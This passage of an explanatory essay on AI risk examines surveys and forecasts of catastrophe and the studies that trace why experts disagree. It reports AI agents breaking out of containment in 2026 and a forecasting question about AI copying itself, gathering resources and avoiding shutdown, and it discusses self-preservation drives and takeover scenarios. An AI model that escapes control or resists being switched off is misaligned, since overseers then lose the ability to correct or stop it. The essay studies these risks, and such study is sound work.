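METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that require judgment, such as designing new ways to evaluate AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers likewise said that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One of them added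 that he had no confidence he would stay better than AI for long at judging which ideas deserve attention.

So the disagreement is largely about how much AI research a computer can grade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Smith quotes, thinks AI research is a lot like mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He expects that once AI matches the best human researchers, each automated researcher will do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. A computer can measure whether a new training method gives a better model, but the full-size test may take weeks on very expensive machines. Doing 50 times as much thinking doesn't provide 50 times as many machines, so someone still has to guess which promising ideas to test at full size.

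Easily graded tests can also understate progress. Rodriguez mentions that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even in the year when it began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Whether an explosion would matter most

Smith is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but thinks people spend too much time arguing about it. If one is possible, he expects it to happen eventually, because no country will give up the advantages of better AI. Slowing progress by half might delay it from 2028 to 2030. He also doubts that alignment research could keep up once AI was improving explosively, since by then a superintelligence would be doing that research and deciding on its own alignment.

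He may be too quick to dismiss two extra years. They would roughly double the time left for someone starting at the end of 2026 to make the first self-improving systems safe. Whether that would help depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker AI.

Smith's other argument is stronger. AI has gone from failing at simple sums to beating every human mathematician on some problems without what people would call an explosion. If it continues at that pace, he expects it to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Its economic effects could also be sudden even if its abilities grow smoothly, because firms tend to adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough to be worth paying for, as they did with electrical machinery. Narayanan would answer that electrifying factories took 40 years. Davidson, who takes explosions seriously, partly agrees with Smith. He expects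 that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further, and he thinks society couldn't handle that either.

Whether r is 0.8 or 1.2 matters little to an office worker who loses their job in 2029, but it matters more to someone who fears an AI takeover. If capability rises step by step, developers can study each system before they build the next, and may catch a dangerous one while they can still switch it off. In an intelligence explosion, the AI they studied could be many generations out of date by the time they understood it.

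## What surveys and forecasts say about the size of the risk

METR could use Anthropic's data to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models, but nobody has data on human extinction, so researchers have to ask people how large they think the risk is. The published answers range from less than one in a thousand to about one in two. Many of them don't contradict one another, because people were answering different questions.

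The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run four since 2016. For the fourth, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580, after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results 21 months after the survey, in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned and a time of new alarm about AI.

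The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), more precise questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of forecasting world events). In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters tried to change one another's minds. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the results.

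In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate the AI risks they knew most about from a list of 24. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) instead reports a YouGov poll of the American public for Yahoo News.

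| Survey | Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | 1,580 published AI researchers, December 2024 | Human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| LEAP, catastrophe | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.08%, 1% and 2% if AI progress is slow; 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid |
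| LEAP, smaller event | Experts, superforecasters and public, May–June 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |
| Persuasion Tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| MIT Delphi study | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
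| Yahoo News/YouGov | 1,770 American adults, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | None reported | 53% think it somewhat or very likely |

### Threshold, deadline and scenario

The MIT threshold is the lowest of the three that researchers call catastrophic or worse. Its financial threshold, $100 billion, is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, and treating that loss as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. LEAP's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, while the event in AI Impacts' question need not kill anyone. One person could therefore give a 20% chance to MIT's catastrophe, 1% to LEAP's and 10% to the AI Impacts event without contradicting themselves.

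People often leave out these details when they repeat the numbers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the MIT result as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". The panel put the chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, but a purely financial loss would have counted as a catastrophe. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described AI Impacts' median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it", which leaves out the half of the question about humans losing power. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it doesn't know how much of the probability researchers put on literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low.

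The MIT risks also can't simply be added up, because they overlap heavily. The same AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But if the same few events accounted for all the risks, the total might be little more than the 21.5% for the largest. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel for a total and warn against inferring one.

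Forecasts depend on the deadline and the assumed pace of progress about as much as on the threshold. In LEAP's rapid scenario, experts think a catastrophe is ten times as likely by 2100 as by 2030. They also think a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. AI's mathematical results in 2026 already go beyond those of a capable assistant, though the rapid scenario also requires very good robots.

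Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the LEAP and MIT forecasts. LEAP's smaller event has about the same monetary threshold as MIT's catastrophe and a far lower threshold for deaths. LEAP's experts gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying those medians gives about a 15% chance by 2031, less than the MIT panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. Some of the remaining gap may exist because only the MIT study counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy.

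The MIT figures are also means, while the LEAP figures are medians. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55%, the median is 10%, but the 55% answer raises the mean to about 18%. AI Impacts' results have roughly this shape. A few very high answers can dominate a mean, whereas a median ignores how extreme they are, which is a drawback if the people who gave them know something the others don't.

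The median can also exaggerate a change. AI Impacts' median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, and every survey median for this kind of question has been either 5% or 10%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of its 2024 question, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If three in a hundred researchers had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

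### Who answers

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 eight times as high as superforecasters did. The experts knew more about AI, but they also moved in different social circles. Among the tournament's experts on all subjects, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People may join the movement because they already have good reasons to worry about AI, or they may start to worry because their friends in it do.

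Superforecasters gave LEAP's smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, so they aren't less worried about every risk. They seem to expect accidents and attacks, but to doubt that these would grow into something that kills hundreds of millions of people.

People who choose to attend a talk about extinction can give very different answers from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question, with the word "unimpeded" added, from people at an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%.

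AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to every researcher it can find, paying many of them $50 and not mentioning risk in the invitation. Still, about 90% of those it invited in 2024 didn't reply. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If p is their true share of the field, then

0.51 = 2p / (2p + 1 − p), so p ≈ 0.34

The median would then fall below 10%, but a third of the field would still put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more. That group would be negligible only if worried researchers had been many times more likely than others to reply.

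AI Impacts argues that such a large bias is implausible. In its 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when they saw extinction mentioned. Researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else. Some known biases lowered the survey's estimates of the risk. For example, people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates but replied less often. This is a good defence of the 2023 survey, but a slightly weaker one of the next survey, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

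AI Impacts probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies in its surveys, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less in the places where it finds respondents. Including people like Hubinger might have raised the average risk estimate, but the companies also employ people who think the danger is exaggerated.

The survey behind November's headlines was much smaller. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of AI researchers favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. The news site Cybernews had questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. "Stopping" is too strong a word for a temporary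 pause. Even if the sample were random, the combined 54.9% who wanted to slow down or pause would have a margin of error of about ten points, so a majority isn't certain.

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. Opinion may have changed after the break-ins of summer 2026, but the surveys' questions and samples were too different to show whether it did.

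Among Cybernews's researchers, 37.9% considered human misuse the greatest danger of the next decade, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. More than four in ten still gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

### How the wording changes the answer

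The largest effect of wording appeared in a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave some members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million.

AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. It also says that the effect has been found only once, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher answers than those who haven't. These are good replies to the claim that researchers who answer 5% really mean almost zero. Karger's new format is hardly neutral either, since mentioning lightning suggests a small number, just as asking for a percentage may suggest a whole one. The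 experiment mostly shows that members of the public had no settled number in mind.

Researchers' dates for powerful AI are nearly as unstable. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. The gap was even wider in 2023, at more than 69 years, according to the review of forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

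RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that used an open question to ask over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can put the chance of disaster at one in ten and still worry more about a problem they see every day. AI Impacts' respondents were also more likely to be seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

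Words like "likely" are even harder to interpret. More than half of the Americans in YouGov's poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. But the median member of the public on LEAP gave only a 35% chance of AI killing 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Destroying humanity would also meet that threshold, so if these groups think alike, many Americans must either expect it to happen after 2050 or use "somewhat likely" for chances well below one half. The poll is better evidence that people are uneasy than of how probable they think extinction is.

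LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute first mislabeled the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. But a forecaster can be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress has a 30% chance. After a reader objected in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to correct its report.

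### The forecasters' record

LEAP's experts have already had one big surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both on that list, so AI reached that milestone in only about a year.

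If the chance of success is the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years means a yearly chance p for which

(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.4, so p ≈ 6%

The experts would therefore have thought success within about a year quite unlikely, and even less likely if they expected AI to improve with time. Unlikely things do happen, so one such miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who use their evidence well should revise their dates in both directions, but these researchers moved theirs closer every time. The largest change, between 2022 and 2023, may come partly from the sample, since the 2023 survey invited authors from six venues instead of two. The release of ChatGPT between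 those surveys is probably the bigger reason.

LEAP's members have changed their minds less. By the panel's eighth wave of questions, 74% had stayed within one point of their first rating of how much AI would change society, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most expected AGI this century, with a median date of 2050. That is more than twenty years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

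None of this directly tests how well anyone judges danger, since someone who underestimates AI's mathematical ability could still overestimate its ability to kill. But LEAP's experts think that faster progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely. If they have underestimated the pace, by their own reasoning their overall estimate of the risk should go up.

Waiting to see who was right about catastrophe won't help much. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts in earlier tournaments put an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Suppose 2030 passes safely. The calmest forecaster gave that a 99.99% chance and the most worried a 99.65% chance, so the safe outcome favours the calmest by only

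0.9999 / 0.9965 ≈ 1.003

which is almost no evidence at all. A catastrophe would favour the worried forecaster 35 to 1, but too late to be of use.

Forecasts of smaller events can be checked sooner. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them, but it suggests that 2030 may have been a cautious date. A run of such results would show whether forecasters understand how governments and companies respond to danger, which is a large part of estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

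### What a guessed probability is worth

Researchers who had barely thought about superhuman machines gave the same 5% as their colleagues. That is reassuring for AI Impacts, because it means that worried people didn't create the result. But if thinking about a question doesn't change the typical answer, 5% may be what people say when they consider something unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

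Language models give similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) tested 241 models from 33 developers on AI Impacts' question and found a median answer of 10%. The models probably learned this figure from text about surveys like this one, so their answers add little to the surveys' findings.

People also read the same articles and repeat one another's figures, so a large sample of them is worth less than it seems. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ (rho), then n respondents are worth about as much as

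n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' survey are worth about ten. Asking 10,000 more would tell the public more precisely what researchers believe, but hardly anything more about AI.

The surveys are still useful as a record of what researchers believe, even if every individual guess is poor. They show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, although AI Impacts notes that people have often claimed nobody in the field does. They also show that the field as a whole does not expect disaster, since nearly half of the researchers put the chance below 10%.

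AI Impacts' other defence is that policy always rests on guesses, even when no official writes down a number. Pinker's complaint about "moods with decimal points" is fair as an objection to false precision, but people who refuse to give a number may be relying on a mood too.

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If AI would halve the world's deaths, as in the earlier calculation, a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by just under 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. That is practically the whole risk if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, but about an eighth of it if the AI experts' 3% is right. The choice between those two figures can therefore decide whether a delay is worthwhile. The choice between AI Impacts' median of 10% and its mean of 18% would matter much less, even if both referred to extinction alone.

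In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey, the Institute for Security and Technology asked people who work in national security to compare the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe with the highest chance they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the chance was at or above that limit. The respondents answered before that summer's break-ins.

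## Where the opposing arguments part ways

Surveys show how far apart people's estimates are, but not why. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% may disagree about what today's systems can do, what will happen next, what would cause what, what a word means or what matters. It helps to know which, because people can settle a dispute about present facts by looking them up, but they may wait decades to settle one about a forecast, and they can't settle one about values with evidence alone.

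### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It involved 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

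The sceptics and the concerned group hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public beginning to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse deep enough to last a million years, so it excluded a world in which AI permanently took charge but left billions of people alive.

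Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because by the end each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would. This stubbornness isn't unique to debates about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

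The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change someone's estimate for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33. The question that best brought the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could work out how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

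In one typical pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would *widen* to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would find them, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is

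0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Answering the best question anyone found would therefore remove about 5% of the disagreement, mainly because nothing alarming had happened. If the event did happen, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a stronger reaction than that of the sceptic in this pair, but they gave the event only a 1% chance. The break-outs of summer 2026 don't answer the question, since the companies could still stop their agents, but they make that 1% chance look too low.

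This is partly arithmetic, because very low estimates are bound to look unlikely to change much in advance, whether or not they are right. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1% by 2030, because then their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

Progress in AI's abilities mattered surprisingly little to the disagreement. One of the 33 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned only 10%. AI did it in 2026, but by the participants' own forecasts, that should change their estimates of the risk only slightly. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 20% instead of about 24%.

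The participants cared more about whether people they already trusted would change their minds. For each group, the most informative question before 2030 was about its own side. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 6%, and otherwise at 32%. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change in either case. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they changed their minds, that would be no reason to follow them. Relying on trusted experts in this way may be sensible, since one who changes their mind has probably learned something. It also means that the same news can leave the two groups further apart.

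### Centuries rather than decades

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They also gave similar chances that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable: 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned put 35% on this happening before 2100 and only 4% on the nine centuries after that. The sceptics put 7.6% on the period before 2100, 12% on the following century and 20% on the rest. (These are medians of separate answers, so they needn't add up.)

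The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, and thought AI would take much longer to master the physical world than to master thinking. They also gave a median probability of about 20% that people would build powerful AI and then not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

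So a good part of the gap is about timing, and another part depends on which outcome people were asked about. The concerned were four to five times as worried as the sceptics about the broad list of bad outcomes before 2100, but more than 150 times as worried about existential catastrophe. Many sceptics thought that AI might do terrible harm but that killing everyone is very hard. Even so, when asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the dispute isn't just about whether a few people would survive.

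Even agreement on a forecast wouldn't always have settled the dispute. The concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But if it happened, ten participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would see no difference. Some would take such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

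Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that arguments with many theoretical steps are a poor guide to it. The concerned started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and two months of argument didn't change either. The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers had chosen because they disagreed, so it is better evidence of what such disagreements consist of than of how common each kind is.

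### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people who work on AI, two thirds of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls the first view "AI as controllable tool" and the second "AI as uncontrollable agent".

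The split helps explain why LeCun and Coxon disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents were tools, somebody failed to contain them securely, but if they had aims of their own, better containment may only delay the problem.

But the camps overlap. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is reasonable, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

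Field's most quoted finding is that 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the name for Bostrom's point about convergent aims, or had heard only the name. Those who knew such terms tended to be more worried. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

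This doesn't show that the sceptics are wrong. A priest knows more theological terms than an atheist, but that doesn't settle whether God exists. People who find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so their worry may have led to their knowledge. The concerned respondents in Field's survey were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could just as easily attribute their worry to that.

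The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% (0.23²) of the variation in that belief. Some of the difference may reflect who was in the sample. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well. If all ten were among those 25 and none of them trusted the off switch, then about a quarter of the other 15 did, and the difference between those 15 and everyone else would be roughly half as large.

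The best way to test Field's suggestion is to teach people the arguments and see whether their views change. He gave each respondent one of four short readings, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and found no significant change in their views. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The sceptics of 2023 had a much stronger one, with 80 hours of study and question sessions with AI risk experts, and their views didn't change either.

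About 90% of the people Field wrote to didn't reply, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence that these beliefs tend to be held together than of how many experts hold them.

### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed the arguments that people make when nobody is asking them for a number, which neither of the other studies did. It used the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews in which many well-known people have discussed AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind each, from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They sorted the premises into five types.

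The table illustrates the types with two guests who hold nearly opposite views, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence forever and has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%.

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What is or was so | LeCun: countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs |
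| Forecast | What will happen | LeCun: superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Cause | What leads to what | LeCun: if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them |
| Definition | What something counts as | Yampolskiy: permanent control of superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine" |
| Value | What is good or bad | Both, without needing to argue for it: human extinction is unacceptable |

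In the models' analysis, LeCun and Yampolskiy contradict each other on seven points, but only three are roots, meaning disagreements that don't depend on any of the others. One root is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, or will keep modifying itself beyond anyone's control. If the two men agreed on that forecast, four other disputes would go away, including whether a better AI is a safer one. LeCun says it is, comparing AI to turbojets, while Yampolskiy compares the task of making AI safe to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

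Another root of the disagreement was the causal question of whether friendly AI systems could stop hostile ones and so make a failure recoverable. The last, labelled factual, was whether the long history of countermeasures provides any evidence about a danger that allows no second chance.

Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic, whether or not the speakers had ever met. For existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For jobs, the figure was only 37%, since a person can believe both that AI will create new work and that it will widen inequality.

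The table shows the kinds of root disagreement the models found. For comparison, it also gives each kind's share of the premises, which is roughly the share of disagreements it would account for if people disagreed equally often about everything they mentioned.

| Type | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
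| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The few remaining disagreements are over definitions. Speakers cite facts more than anything else, but their opponents seldom dispute those facts. On existential risk, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements are over causes and forecasts. On jobs, nearly half are over forecasts, mostly about whether new work will replace the old as it has before.

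The result depends on counting forecasts separately from facts. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* divided premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral, with no separate type for forecasts. If forecasts counted as facts, factual premises would make up 45% of the roots of disagreement on existential risk, more than causal premises do.

The labels are sometimes doubtful too. LeCun claims that objective-driven AI can include guardrails such as "obey humans". The models classed this as a fact, although nobody has finished building that kind of AI. They gave the same label to Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance, which is nearly true by definition. LeCun can accept that premise and still deny that a failure of AI would be an existential catastrophe, which is a claim about causes.

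Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models reported the speakers' arguments accurately, but the check didn't test whether the models sorted the disagreements correctly. One host also chose all the guests, who were more likely to be scientists and entrepreneurs than, for example, people whom a program had wrongly refused a loan. Giving the percentages to one decimal place makes the results look more exact than they are.

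The finding that values play a small role calls for particular caution, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the 2023 collaboration gave people every chance to reveal hidden values, and it also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes. But that project asked people how likely a catastrophe was, which their values shouldn't affect. Values matter more once people ask what to do. LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about how large a chance of it is worth taking for longer lives. Jones used a model to show that this judgment can decide the matter.

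In the podcast, for example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help, which are causal questions that evidence could answer. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help those it hurts, a dispute that better forecasts would not resolve.

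### What two rival camps signed together

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two camps jointly agreed on. It grew out of a workshop that July, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Until then, they expected that people whose tasks were taken over by AI could usually move to other tasks, and that when AI took over part of AI research, some other part would hold the work up. They also agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

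More surprisingly, they agreed that if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

The two camps disagree about how strong AGI could be built. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will produce it in a laboratory by making models bigger. They expect it to require long interaction with the real world, which limits how fast it can arrive, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects automated AI research to bring it quickly. The camps also disagree about how well high test scores predict useful work, and about whether other safeguards could contain strong AGI if alignment failed. The *AI 2027* team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In the podcast study's terms, almost all of these disputes are about causes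 and forecasts rather than present facts.

Their shared predictions have had mixed results in the first year. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The best model scored 8% when the test's makers introduced it in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which is substantial progress toward the predicted level.

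Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction has already failed, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an unexpectedly fast method for solving a famous logic problem. Both camps had also thought AI wouldn't be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, but OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

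Both camps erred in the same direction, which counts somewhat in favour of those who expect faster progress. The *AI 2027* team had only just agreed to the forecast for 2029, because they thought strong AGI by 2027 was plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that mathematics never needed the slow interaction with the world that they think strong AGI requires, but they signed the prediction without making an exception for mathematics.

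The essay's forecast about AI research is harder to judge. The two camps expected partial automation to speed up research, "but not dramatically so". METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic.

They also said none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. That position seems safe for now, because OpenAI's agents, working without help, still fail at about one in seven research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

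## How each view turns into a problem and a policy

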